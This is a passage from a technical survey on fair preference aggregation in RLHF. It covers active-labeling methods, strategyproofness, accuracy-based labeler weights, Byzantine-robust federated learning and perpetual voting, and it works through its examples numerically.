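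The target group also had little room to improve, since its results with equal priorities were already within 0.06 points of those from full labeling. The worst-served tenth had more room, 0.5 to 0.7 points, but lowering $\rho$ with equal priorities raised its results by only about 0.1. Each target group had seven personas and each setting used a single fixed random seed, so differences this small could easily be noise.

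The 0.13-point figure shows that giving a group more of the labeling budget doesn't guarantee it better service, so a developer has to test the trained model on that group before promising an improvement. Priorities may still matter in some cases, but in these experiments better methods helped more. WAPA beat random and uncertainty-based selection by at least 0.37 points on every measure in the same two collections. Smoothing the AI guesses on the unlabeled comparisons raised the worst-served tenth by 0.25 to 0.58 points, more than any change of welfare setting did.

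### When the reference models make the same mistake

WAPA finds badly represented people by comparing the base model's predictions with the reference models', so it can miss people whose preferences all the models predict wrongly. Suppose every model gives a probability of 0.9 that someone prefers the first answer, but the person prefers the second. The true error is 0.81, while the estimate $s$ is 0.09. If this happens often, the person's questions look unhelpful and their estimated utility is high, so the first and third factors both lead WAPA to ask someone else.

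Three reference models protect against this less than three independent ones would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models on judging how sentences relate and found that, because of shared errors, they provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent votes. At the same average correlation, three models would be worth about 1.7 votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so stronger reference models might not solve the problem.

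The OpinionQA results suggest that WAPA misses many of the worst-represented people. Ding and colleagues included an oracle that sees every answer before choosing which labels to buy. Switching from equal priority and $\rho=1$ to double priority and $\rho=-5$ raised the oracle's result for the worst-represented tenth by 16 to 18 points, and WAPA's by 1 to 3. No real method could match the oracle, because even perfect reference models can't foresee every individual answer, but the difference is large. In another test, on Roleplay, the researchers targeted the tenth of personas with the lowest estimated utility. Those personas gained over 3 points from double priority and $\rho=-5$, but the tenth who were worst represented at the end did slightly worse than before.

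New labels don't correct these mistakes, because WAPA chooses the whole batch before seeing any of them. The third factor changes during selection, but only based on estimates from the frozen predictions. A person's priority wouldn't change if their first 50 answers all contradicted the reference models, or if training served them badly. Ding and colleagues leave to future work a version that updates its choices between rounds of labeling. Such a version could begin by asking everyone a few randomly chosen questions, which would use part of the budget but could reveal people whom all the models misjudge.

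## Weighting labelers by accuracy when they may misreport

WAPA, like most of the other schemes so far, treats every answer as honest. But labelers, the people who supply the comparisons, may care what the model says, and some could get a result they prefer by misreporting. Under APPA, a group can gain weight by under-reporting its scores, but labelers can also benefit from misreporting when the weights are fixed. A rule is truthful, or strategyproof, if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

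### Misreporting under fixed weights

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses examples with two labelers to prove that labelers can gain by misreporting their preferences under existing methods. Suppose answer A scores 0.5 for brevity and 0.5 for humor, while answer B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for humor. Labeler 1 cares only about brevity and labeler 2 only about humor. Their total satisfaction is 1 with A and 0.75 with B, so a rule that maximizes the total picks A, which gives labeler 1 a satisfaction of 0.5. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike humor as much as they like brevity, their reported satisfaction with A drops to 0. The reported totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the rule picks B and labeler 1's actual satisfaction rises to 0.75.

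The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF. Suppose labeler 2 now cares equally about brevity and humor, so that A is worth 0.5 to both labelers and B is worth 0.375 to labeler 2. With honest reports, the worst-off rule picks A. The lie makes labeler 1 look worst off under A, and the rule switches to B. This example assumes a policy that always gives the same answer. A policy that could mix the two would give B about 57% of the time, and labeler 1 would get 0.64 instead of 0.75, which is still more than the 0.5 from honest reports.

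In the worst case, a single labeler who lies can make the trained policy almost worthless to everyone. In the paper's example, one labeler claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody values, and an answer with a lot of that feature beats the answer all the other labelers want. This works only if the others' preferences are weak compared with the strongest preference the rule accepts. Rescaling everyone's preferences to the same overall strength would block this lie, but not the one in the two-labeler examples.

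### What truthfulness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that with $k$ labelers, any truthful rule can yield as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable total satisfaction. The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a truthful rule must follow one fixed voter, choose only between two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of these two kinds.

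Suppose ten labelers each have a different favorite answer, which they value at 1, and all share the same second choice, which they value almost as much. The second choice has a total value of nearly 10, while each favorite has a total value of about 1 because the other nine labelers get almost nothing from it. A rule that follows one labeler picks that person's favorite and so achieves about a tenth of the highest possible total.

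To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a policy can adjust every feature of its answers independently. Their method estimates how much each labeler values each feature, then takes the median across labelers for each feature. It chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable medians consistent with the estimation error. Exaggeration doesn't help, because a labeler who already values a feature more than the median labeler can't raise the median by claiming to value it even more. Estimation error leaves a small incentive to lie, which shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeler.

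The assumption about features is strong, since an answer can't be made both shorter and more detailed at will. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels. If 80% of labelers value a feature at 1 and 20% value it at −5, the average is −0.2, so the policy that maximizes total satisfaction avoids the feature. The median is 1, so the truthful method provides as much of the feature as it can. The paper's guarantee on total satisfaction relies on the median approaching the average as the number of labelers grows. That happens when preferences are spread symmetrically, but in this example the median stays at 1 and the average at −0.2 however many labelers there are.

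### When ordinary RLHF is truthful

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026) that ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons becomes truthful under certain conditions. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, they assume that each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features.

One condition is that the training questions have the same distribution as the questions the model faces in use. The trained model then affects everyone's welfare exactly as if it answered each question by picking a labeler at random and copying that person's choice. With the eighty and the twenty, it would give A 80% of the time. (This describes a model that answers with the fitted probabilities, as at $\beta=1$ in that example, and not one that amplifies the majority.)

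The other condition is that labels contain no noise, so each person always picks the answer they prefer. A vote can then only move the model towards one answer or the other, and an honest vote moves it towards the one the person prefers. Noise gives people a reason to exaggerate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who slightly prefers A picks it perhaps 60% of the time, but they could push the model further towards A by picking it every time.

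If each labeler also has the same weight on every question, the procedure amounts to a random dictatorship, a lottery over whose wishes to follow. Labelers still have no incentive to misreport, whatever the weights, provided that the developer fixes the weights before seeing any reports. GR-DPO, MaxMin-RLHF and APPA don't meet this condition because their weights depend on the reports.

Random dictatorship can also reduce total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that this loss has no limit in the worst case. The largest losses arise when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. The loss was moderate on four sets of real choices, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. But some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers were worse off than if the model had picked its answers at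 random.

### Rewarding accurate predictions

Adaptive weights can encourage honesty if they reward it. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, proposed weighting labelers by how accurate their past feedback was, and Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, extended the idea to tasks such as reporting traffic. Each labeler is in effect a preference group of one. In every round, the platform takes three steps:

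1. It shows the labelers $m$ prompts, each with two possible answers, such as "the road is congested" and "the road is clear". Labeler $i$ reports a probability $r_{ij}$ that the first answer to prompt $j$ is correct.
2. It averages the reports using the current weights and trains the model on the result with DPO.
3. Once it learns the truth $z_j$, which is 1 if the first answer was correct and 0 otherwise, it updates each labeler's weight:

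$$w_i\;\leftarrow\;w_i\Big(1-\eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(r_{ij}-z_j)^2\Big)$$

Every weight starts at 1 and shrinks over time, but accurate labelers lose less, so their share of the total grows.

The squared error gives labelers a reason to report honestly. If a labeler believes that the first answer is correct with probability $q$ and reports $r$, the expected squared error is $(r-q)^2+q(1-q)$, by the same algebra as in WAPA's error estimate. It is lowest when $r=q$. The expected weight falls linearly as the expected squared error rises, so reporting $q$ also maximizes the expected weight. Any loss of weight carries over to later rounds, so a labeler can't gain by lying now and being honest later.

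Hedge, the usual exponential form of multiplicative weights, uses the same squared error but multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta(r-z)^2}$ instead. This rule is not truthful, because the exponential curve flattens as errors grow, so making a large error even larger reduces the weight relatively little. Labelers therefore do best by shifting their reports toward the outcome they think more likely, reporting higher than their belief if it is above 0.5 and lower if it is below 0.5.

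Hao and Duan also give an example of a badly designed rule, which sets a labeler's weight to 1 if the report is within 0.2 of the truth, to 0.5 if it is between 0.2 and 0.5 away, and to 0 otherwise. A labeler who believes the first answer has a 0.6 probability of being correct, and reports 0.6, gets a weight of 0.5 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, for an expected weight of 0.3. Reporting 0.8 instead raises the weight to 1 if the first answer is correct, which doubles the expected weight to 0.6. The next table compares this rule with the other two for the same labeler, with a large step size, $\eta=1$, to make the differences visible.

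| Report (true belief 0.6) | Expected weight, badly designed rule | Expected weight, Hao and Duan's rule | Expected weight, Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.760 | 0.790 |
| 0.68 | 0.300 | 0.754 | 0.794 |
| 0.80 | 0.600 | 0.720 | 0.787 |
| 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.747 |

The advantage over Hedge almost disappears at realistic step sizes. At $\eta=0.05$, this labeler, whose belief is 0.6, does best under Hedge by reporting 0.602. Hao and Duan's rule distorts reports by a similar amount if labelers care about their share of the total weight, which determines their influence. Their proof covers only the weight before rescaling. With one rival who reports 1, a labeler with a belief of 0.6 maximizes their expected share after one round by reporting about 0.598.

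### How good the guarantee is

The paper measures the platform's performance by regret, which is the total squared error of the weighted average minus that of the single most accurate labeler. With $N$ labelers, $T$ rounds and a step size of $\eta=\tfrac23\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$,

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

The excess error grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero, at the same rate as the error bound for group DRO. Adding labelers raises the bound only slightly, because the bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of $N$.

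The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With five labelers, the bound on the average excess error is 0.60 after 20 rounds and 0.12 after 500. Reporting 0.5 every time gives an error of 0.25, and the bound doesn't drop below that until round 116. If the platform updates the model once a week, one of the schedules the paper mentions, reaching round 116 takes more than two years.

Hao and Duan proved that a more accurate new labeler eventually overtakes an established one in weight, though this may take many rounds. If the established labeler has ten times the newcomer's weight and an average squared error that is 0.1 higher, their formula gives an upper bound of about 430 rounds, using the step size for a 500-round run with five labelers.

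In a simulation with five labelers and 20 prompts per round, the most accurate labeler's share of the weight rose from 0.2 to over 0.9 within 500 rounds. When the platform could consult only one labeler per round, a modified rule gave the best labeler a share of nearly 0.8 after 2,500 rounds. However, the best labeler was easy to identify because its reports were never more than 0.1 from the truth, while the second-best reported about 0.5 every time and the other three leaned towards the wrong answer.

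The language-model test used real radio measurements and GPT-2, in its 124-million-parameter version and larger ones. The model had to judge whether a WiFi channel was busy or idle, over 20 rounds with 20,000 training examples each. Hao and Duan's rule had the highest win rate of the methods tested, but the paper shows the rates only in plots. The win rate counts the prompts that the trained model got right and the original model got wrong, without subtracting those that the original model got right and the trained model got wrong.

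Hedge left the model worse than before in this test, in which none of the prompts asked for an opinion. Labelers trying only to maximize their weight would misreport too little to explain this, so the misreports were probably larger than the theory predicts.

### Labelers who care about the answer

Hao and Duan's proof assumes that labelers want only a high weight, perhaps because it determines their pay. Their 2024 paper describes labelers as wanting to pull the result towards their own preferences, but models them as maximizing their total weight over time. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume that labelers care about the final policy, and argue that this is more realistic.

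A labeler who cares about the answer can lie and lose little weight. Suppose a shopkeeper wants navigation software to send drivers past the shop. The shopkeeper believes with probability 0.6 that the road is clear but reports 1. If the shopkeeper has 20% of the total weight, the lie raises the weighted average by 8 percentage points. At $\eta=0.05$, it reduces the shopkeeper's weight by less than 1%. The penalty is small because the regret bound requires a small step size. Lying in every round would roughly halve the shopkeeper's weight, relative to honest reporting, in about 85 rounds, but an occasional lie about an important question would barely reduce it, and a lie in the final round would carry no penalty.

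Whether a rule encourages honest reporting depends on what labelers want. In 2024, Hao and Duan argued that taking the median report does not encourage honesty, because labelers would all try to match the median in the hope that the platform adopts their report. In their 2026 paper, they treat the median as a rule that does encourage honesty but is inaccurate, following research in which people want the outcome to be close to their own position.

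### When nobody can check the answer

The platform must also be able to learn the truth later. In California, for example, almost 40,000 road sensors collect traffic data, which outside companies receive after a delay. Labelers do best by predicting the recorded outcome, which is nearly the same as predicting the truth if sensor errors are rare. If the recorded outcome is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, a labeler's best report differs from their belief by at most $\varepsilon$, and the average regret rises by at most $2\varepsilon$.

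If the record shows popular opinion, however, predicting it can be very different from stating one's own preference. No measurement can settle whether a reply to a grieving user should mention God. The 2024 paper worked with summaries of online posts and treated the summary that customers preferred as the correct one. Suppose customers split 80 to 20 between answers A and B, labelers split the same way, and each labeler reports their own preference with certainty. The average squared error is then 0.2 for labelers who prefer A and 0.8 for those who prefer B. With many prompts per round and $\eta=0.05$, each labeler in the majority has about 22 times the weight of one in the minority after 100 rounds. The minority's share of the total weight falls from 20% to about 1%, although nobody has lied or made a mistake.

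A labeler who wanted to keep as much weight as possible would report 0.8, whichever answer they preferred. The rule would still reward honest predictions of what customers like, but the platform would learn nothing about what the labelers themselves want.

### Reliability estimated from agreement

When platforms don't know the correct answers, they often estimate reliability from how well labelers agree with each other. One option is expectation-maximization, which MaxMin-RLHF uses to infer groups. In each round, the algorithm uses everyone's reports to estimate the probability that each answer is correct, giving more weight to reliable labelers. It then raises the reliability scores of labelers who agreed with those estimates and lowers the scores of the rest.

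Hao and Duan proved that this way of weighting labelers rewards siding with the majority. Suppose five labelers each start with an estimated reliability of 0.7, and four of them choose A. If the fifth also chooses A, the method gives A a 0.99 probability of being correct. If the fifth chooses B, that probability is still 0.93. The fifth labeler therefore receives 0.99 of the credit for a correct answer by choosing A and only 0.07 by choosing B, so even a labeler who is sure that B is correct does better by choosing A.

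The error can persist indefinitely. Hao and Duan describe a case in which one labeler is always right and all the others are always wrong in the same way. The method can settle on the majority's answers, treat the accurate labeler as unreliable and be wrong in every round.

MaxMin-RLHF handles disagreement among labelers by using a separate reward model rather than a lower reliability score. Developers may therefore treat the same disagreement as evidence of a second preference group or of poor labeling, depending on what they assumed beforehand.

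### Shutting out suspected attackers

The same problem is worse in federated training because the server never sees the participants' data. A participant could deliberately send a harmful update, and *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) presents a proof that a single attacker can make any fixed weighted sum of updates equal any value the attacker chooses. Defenses therefore screen for suspicious updates and reduce or remove their influence.

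Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, propose FedLAW, which learns the clients' weights together with the model. ("Byzantine" is the technical term for participants who may behave in arbitrary ways.) If $L_i$ is client $i$'s loss, the method solves

$$\min_{\theta}\,\min_{w}\;\sum_i w_i L_i(\theta)$$

The weights must sum to one, none may exceed a cap, and at most $s$ of the $n$ clients may have a weight above zero. FedLAW moves weight away from clients with high losses, which is the reverse of what group DRO does.

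In each round, the server makes a trial update to the model and asks every client for its new loss and gradient. A client scores well if its loss is low and its original gradient points in the same direction as the weighted average of the new gradients. The server sets the weights of all but the $s$ highest-scoring clients to zero and adjusts the remaining weights to respect the cap.

Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW on image recognition with 200 clients, up to 40% of them attackers. In one test on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, 40% of the clients trained on deliberately wrong labels. FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for the best alternative. When attackers instead reversed their gradients and the clients' data differed more, FedLAW reached 59.4% and the best alternative 56.2%. The weights usually settled within 20 rounds. Honest clients held different mixes of images,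 but they all agreed on what each image showed.

### When dissent looks like an attack

Groups with different preferences have no such agreement. At the start of DPO training, swapping the winner and loser of a comparison exactly reverses its gradient. A group that honestly prefers B therefore sends the same update as an attacker who prefers A but has flipped all the labels, so the update alone cannot distinguish them.

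Suppose the eighty and the twenty are 100 clients training a shared policy, and the server allows for 20 attackers by setting $s=80$ and capping each weight at $1/80$. The weights start equal, so the average gradient favors A. The twenty who prefer B have gradients that point the other way and higher losses after the trial update, so the first weight update sets all their weights to zero. Training then proceeds as if everyone preferred A. With equal weights, the reward gap between A and B would settle at 1.39, but with only the eighty left, it keeps growing.

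The limit on the number of active clients makes this more likely, because the server always drops at least $n-s$ clients, even when none is an attacker. A group that agrees with the others on most questions may send updates that point in roughly the same direction as theirs, but it can still lose all its weight if it differs more than anyone else. Real attackers would sometimes protect such a group by ranking below it. A group-conditioned policy would also reduce the danger, because the groups' updates would conflict less, but the server would still drop the same number of clients.

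Federated learning researchers have known about this problem for years. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* notes that a suspicious update can come from an honest client whose data are legitimately different. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) points out that defenses based on the distance between updates generally assume all clients have similar data. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) warns that removing too many clients leaves a model that reflects only those who remain. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) describes a fundamental trade-off between robustness and including minority perspectives in its impact statement.

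A developer can at least measure how much a defense harms honest participants. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), which studies defenses on data divided among real hospitals, separates the damage an attacking hospital does from the effect of losing that hospital's honest data. For preferences, the developer could similarly train the model with and without data from a dissenting group it knows to be honest, then check how well each version serves that group.

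Before reducing anyone's weight, the developer could also ask some questions twice. Careless labelers often contradict themselves, while people with unusual but settled views mostly don't. Repeating questions wouldn't expose attackers who consistently imitate a minority, so the developer would also have to verify who the labelers are. Questions with known answers can show who is careful about facts, but weights based on them are best used only for factual questions. Using those weights for questions of value would give more influence to whichever groups happened to do well on the factual ones.

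## Perpetual voting: weights that depend on past satisfaction

Voting theorists have studied adaptive weights in a simpler setting than model training. The same people vote repeatedly, and those who lost earlier votes get more weight in later ones. Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting*, introduced the theory with an example of five friends who have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. Under majority rule they would eat French food every time, but it seems fairer to eat Indian food two weeks out of five.

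The same thing happens in larger groups. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) point out that if the same 51% of voters always agree, they make 100% of the decisions under majority rule. Chandak et al. look for rules that give a group a share of the decisions roughly equal to its share of the voters.

### Five dinners under the simplest rule

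In each round, every voter approves one or more options, and the option whose supporters have the highest total weight wins. One of the simplest rules, Perpetual PAV, gives each voter a weight of $1/(1+s)$, where $s$ is the number of past rounds in which an option the voter approved won. (PAV stands for proportional approval voting, a method of electing committees that dates from 1895.)

| Round | Weight of each French voter | Weight of each Indian voter | Total for French | Total for Indian | Winner |
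|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | French |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Indian |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 | French |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | Tie, here broken for Indian |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 | French |

The friends eat French food three times and Indian food twice, whereas under majority rule they would eat French food all five times. If the tie in round 4 went to French food instead, Indian food would win round 5, and the split would still be 3 to 2.

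### Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota

Lackner compared eight rules and recommended two others. Under Perpetual Consensus, every voter starts with a weight of one. After each round, the rule subtracts a total of $n$, the number of voters, in equal shares from the winning option's supporters who have positive weight. It then adds one to every voter's weight. Voters whose weight is zero or below have no say until it rises above zero.

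In the dinner example, a French win takes 1.67 points from each of its three supporters, and an Indian win takes 2.5 from each of its two. Members of a small group therefore lose more points per win and wait longer for the next one.

Perpetual Quota instead compares each voter's wins with the number that voter could reasonably expect, called the voter's quota. In each round, it finds the most popular option that the voter approves and adds the fraction of all voters who approve that option to the quota. The voter's weight is the quota minus past wins, or zero if that is negative. Each French voter's quota grows by 0.6 wins per round and each Indian voter's by 0.4, so after five rounds their quotas are three wins and two.

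| Round | Consensus: French, Indian | Quota: French, Indian | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2 | 1.8, 0.8 | French |
| 2 | 1, 4 | 0.6, 1.6 | Indian |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 2.4, 0.4 | French |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 1.2, 1.2 | Indian (under Quota, by breaking a tie) |
| 5 | 5, 0 | 3.0, 0 | French |

Both rules also produce a 3 to 2 split. Under Perpetual Consensus, each of the five friends is back to one point after round 5, so the cycle repeats.

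### Proportionality, losing streaks and uncontroversial decisions

The rules differ more when preferences change from round to round. Lackner tested them against three properties:

- **Simple proportionality.** If $n$ voters each want a single option, and want the same one for $n$ rounds, each option wins as many rounds as it has supporters.
- **Bounded dry spells.** For a given number of voters, there is a limit on how many rounds in a row anyone can lose.
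- **Independence of uncontroversial decisions.** Adding a decision on which everyone agrees doesn't change the outcome of any other decision. Otherwise, whoever sets the agenda could add easy items to influence the contested ones.

The table includes two more rules. Perpetual Equality gives any voter more weight than all the voters with more wins combined, so it is close to the worst-off rule behind MaxMin-RLHF. Perpetual Phragmén, which Lackner and Jan Maly added later, also divides a load among the supporters of a winning option, but gives a smaller share to those who already carry a large load.

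| Rule | Simple proportionality | Bounded dry spells | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | No | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Equality | No | No | Yes |
| Perpetual PAV, 1/(1+s) | Yes | No | No |
| Perpetual Quota | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Phragmén | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Consensus | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an exception |

Perpetual Equality fails proportionality because it gives little weight to group size. If one friend always disagreed with the other four, that friend would choose two of the five dinners instead of one.

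Perpetual PAV fails independence because every win lowers a voter's weight, even a win that nobody opposed. Suppose the five friends make two unanimous decisions between the first and second dinners. The French voters then have three wins each and the Indian voters two, so their total weights are 0.75 and 0.67, and the second dinner is French instead of Indian.

Under Perpetual Consensus, a unanimous decision normally leaves the weights unchanged, since each voter loses one point and gains one. This holds only while every weight is positive, because the published formula subtracts points only from voters with positive weights. After the fourth dinner, the two Indian voters are at zero. If all five friends then agreed on something, the whole deduction would come from the three French voters, and the sixth dinner would be Indian instead of French.

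The limit on losing streaks can also be too high to help much. For Perpetual Consensus with $n$ voters, Lackner proved a limit of $(n^2+3n)/4$ rounds, which is 10 for five voters but 115 for twenty. Perpetual Phragmén has a limit of $2n-1$ rounds, or 39 for twenty voters.

No rule can guarantee everyone a fair share when preferences change freely. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no decisions and 1,024 voters, one for each possible pattern of ten answers. Whatever the group decides, one voter loses all ten times, even though in each round half of the voters give the same answer as that voter.

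Lackner also ran 10,000 simulations in which 20 voters, split into clusters of 6 and 14, made 20 decisions. Perpetual Quota was among the best rules at giving voters their quota and at spreading influence evenly, and it did best under most of the other assumptions tested. Majority rule, Perpetual Equality and a lottery to decide whose wishes to follow did worst.

### What simple rules cannot do

Perpetual Consensus is harder to explain than $1/(1+s)$, so Lackner and Maly (2021) asked in *Perpetual Voting: The Axiomatic Lens* how much a simpler rule could achieve. They studied rules that change a voter's weight only after a win or only after a loss, by an amount that doesn't depend on the other voters. No rule of either kind can have more than one of the three properties, and none can limit losing streaks.

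Losing streaks can be arbitrarily long because these rules count wins or losses without regard to when they happened. Under $1/(1+s)$, someone with 99 wins has a weight of 0.01. If this person then disagrees repeatedly with someone who has 49 wins, the second person wins the next 50 rounds. More early wins would allow a longer losing streak.

Rules that count only losses can't be proportional either. One such rule adds one to a voter's weight after every loss. Suppose three of six voters want the same option and the other three each want a different one. Over six rounds, the three who agree should win three times, but this rule gives them at least four wins, so at least one of the others never wins.

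Among rules that count only wins, $1/(1+s)$ is the only one that always gives a group at least its share of the rounds so far, rounded down to a whole number, when preferences stay fixed. *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2023) proves that no rule of this kind keeps such a guarantee once preferences can change. Perpetual Phragmén still guarantees a minimum share, and Perpetual Consensus still guarantees that no group gets much more than its share. The paper also proves that no rule can provide both a stronger form of Phragmén's guarantee and the guarantee Consensus provides. Choosing between the two rules therefore means deciding whether it is worse for a minority to get too little or for anyone to get too much.

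### How rarely can everyone lose?

Even with a limit on losing streaks, a voter could lose most of the time. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, asked whether a rule can keep every voter's total number of losses small. If two voters want opposite things in every round, one of them must lose at least half the time, so the answer depends on how often voters conflict. With two options, the conflict number $C$ is the largest number of rounds in which any one pair of voters has no option that both approve.

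Their rule multiplies a voter's weight by $1+\varepsilon$ after each loss and picks the option whose opponents have the least total weight. This is multiplicative weights, as in group DRO, with a count of lost votes in place of the training loss. With $N$ voters, $k$ options and $T$ rounds, nobody's losses exceed a constant multiple of

$$T^{\,1-\frac{1}{k+1}}\,(C\,k\ln N)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

With two options and a fixed conflict number, this limit grows as $T^{2/3}$. Over eight times as many rounds, the limit on anyone's losses is only four times as high, so the limit on the share of rounds they lose is halved. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that some strategy achieves roughly $\sqrt{T}$, close to the best possible. But their proof doesn't provide a practical rule, and searching for the strategy by brute force takes exponential time.

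Majority rule can do much worse. Suppose that in every round the same voter approves only pizza, two others approve only curry, and everyone else approves both, so curry wins by one vote. If the two curry voters are a different pair each round, no two people conflict more than once, yet the pizza voter loses every time.

Always satisfying the most dissatisfied voter can also leave someone badly off. Kozachinskiy and colleagues constructed a sequence of decisions in which this rule repeatedly makes all the other voters who still have a stake lose at the same time, until someone has lost half of the rounds. This is a further argument against strict worst-off rules, because the rule can fail to protect the worst-off voter, which is its purpose.

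However, keeping losses low is a different goal from proportionality. With any fixed $\varepsilon$, a person who always opposes four others gains weight until their weight equals that of the four combined. The two sides then take turns winning, so in the long run the one person wins half of the rounds instead of the proportional fifth.

### Free-riding on votes that are already won

As under APPA, voters can gain weight by appearing less satisfied than they are. Lackner noted this in 2020, and *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) studies it in detail. A voter free-rides by withholding approval from an option they like that will win anyway. The voter still gets the option, but the rule records a loss for them and gives them more weight in later votes.

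A small version of an example from their proof has four voters and two decisions. Everyone wants A in the first decision. In the second, voters 1 and 2 want B, while voters 3 and 4 want A. Ties go to A. If everyone votes honestly, all the weights are equal, the second vote is a tie, and A wins both times.

Now suppose voter 1 pretends to want B in the first decision. A still wins by three votes to one. The next table gives the weights and totals in the second decision for Perpetual PAV and the two rules that Lackner recommended.

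| Rule | Weight of voter 1 | Weight of each other voter | Total for B | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual PAV, 1/(1+s) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Perpetual Consensus | 2 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Perpetual Quota | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under all three rules, B wins the second decision, so voter 1 gets what they want both times. Independence of uncontroversial decisions doesn't protect Consensus or Quota, because the lie makes the first decision look controversial. The lie's success also depends on others staying honest. If all four voters tried it, B would win the first decision, although nobody wants it.

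Lackner and colleagues proved that free-riding can succeed under every rule but one in two broad families, which include Perpetual PAV and several versions of the worst-off rule. The exception is the rule that maximizes total satisfaction, which here means picking the option with the most approvals each time. It is immune because it ignores past satisfaction, so it also doesn't compensate minorities.

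### When free-riding backfires

A voter who gains weight too early can lose later decisions. Lackner and colleagues give an example with five voters and five decisions, where the rule raises the lowest number of wins as far as possible at each decision. If voter 1 votes honestly, they win the second, fourth and fifth decisions. If they instead free-ride by misreporting their preference on the second, which is unanimous, the rule compensates them with a win in the third. That changes who is worst off, and voter 1 loses the last two decisions, winning two in total instead of three.

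Free-riding can't cause such losses under the leximin rule, and it sometimes benefits the free-rider. The rule selects the outcomes of all the decisions together, maximizing the satisfaction of the worst-off voter first, then that of the next worst-off, and so on.

Lackner and colleagues simulated 1,000 elections, each with 20 voters and 20 decisions made one at a time, to see how often free-riding backfires. Among cases where free-riding on a single decision changed a voter's satisfaction, it made the voter worse off in an average of 3.7% under Perpetual PAV and 17.2% under a sequential version of leximin. They call this risk considerable, but free-riding helped in the large majority of these cases, and the 3.7% chance of harm under Perpetual PAV is unlikely to deter a voter who cares about the outcome.

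Computational difficulty may be a better deterrent to free-riding. When a rule plans all the decisions together, finding the winners is NP-hard for most of the rules studied, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. When decisions come one at a time, finding each winner is easy, but working out whether a voter can gain by free-riding is still NP-hard under Perpetual PAV. The voter would also need to know everyone's preferences in all the later decisions. However, the researchers acknowledge that modern software often solves such problems in practice. A voter willing to gamble can also free-ride without working out the complete answer.

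### From votes to training updates

In perpetual voting, each decision is final. Later votes can't undo a French dinner the friends have already eaten, so taking turns gives each side something lasting. A training update, by contrast, changes the model only slightly, and later updates can undo it. If two groups take turns pulling a shared policy towards opposite answers to the same prompt, neither keeps its earlier wins, and users see only the final model. The closest equivalent to a series of dinners is probably a set of different prompts, where a group could give way on one topic and get its preferred answer on another.

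Satisfaction is also harder to measure during training. A voting rule can count wins from people's ballots, whereas a training system estimates satisfaction from a loss or a reward score. A group can therefore report low scores for every answer, as in the calculation for APPA, and doesn't need to find a vote that is already won. Scoring rules that reward honest forecasts don't solve this problem, since nobody can later check how satisfied a group was.

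Some work on perpetual voting already uses estimated preferences. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025), a separate program learns each voter's preferences and votes for them when they are absent. Absences made the results less proportional and lengthened losing streaks, but with the delegates, most fairness measures did not differ significantly from those with full turnout. Shah and colleagues also describe an experiment closer to preference groups, in which Chandak and colleagues trained a model of each country's moral judgments on a large survey and let these models vote under perpetual rules. The decisions represented the countries better than those of a single model trained on everyone's responses.

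Learned preferences make free-riding harder, because a voter can't easily misreport a single vote that a program casts for them. But if the program wrongly predicts that a voter approves the winning option, the rule counts a loss as a win and lowers that voter's weight when it should have raised it.

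## The rules compared, and why weights can oscillate

The eight schemes differ most in what makes a weight grow and what, if anything, stops it. The last column of the table assumes that everyone else reports honestly.

| Scheme | Signal | Update | Policy | What stops a weight growing | What a misreporting group could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Loss on the group's examples | Multiply by an exponential of the loss, then rescale | Shared | Nothing, while its loss stays higher | Extra weight, by answering at random where it has no strong view |
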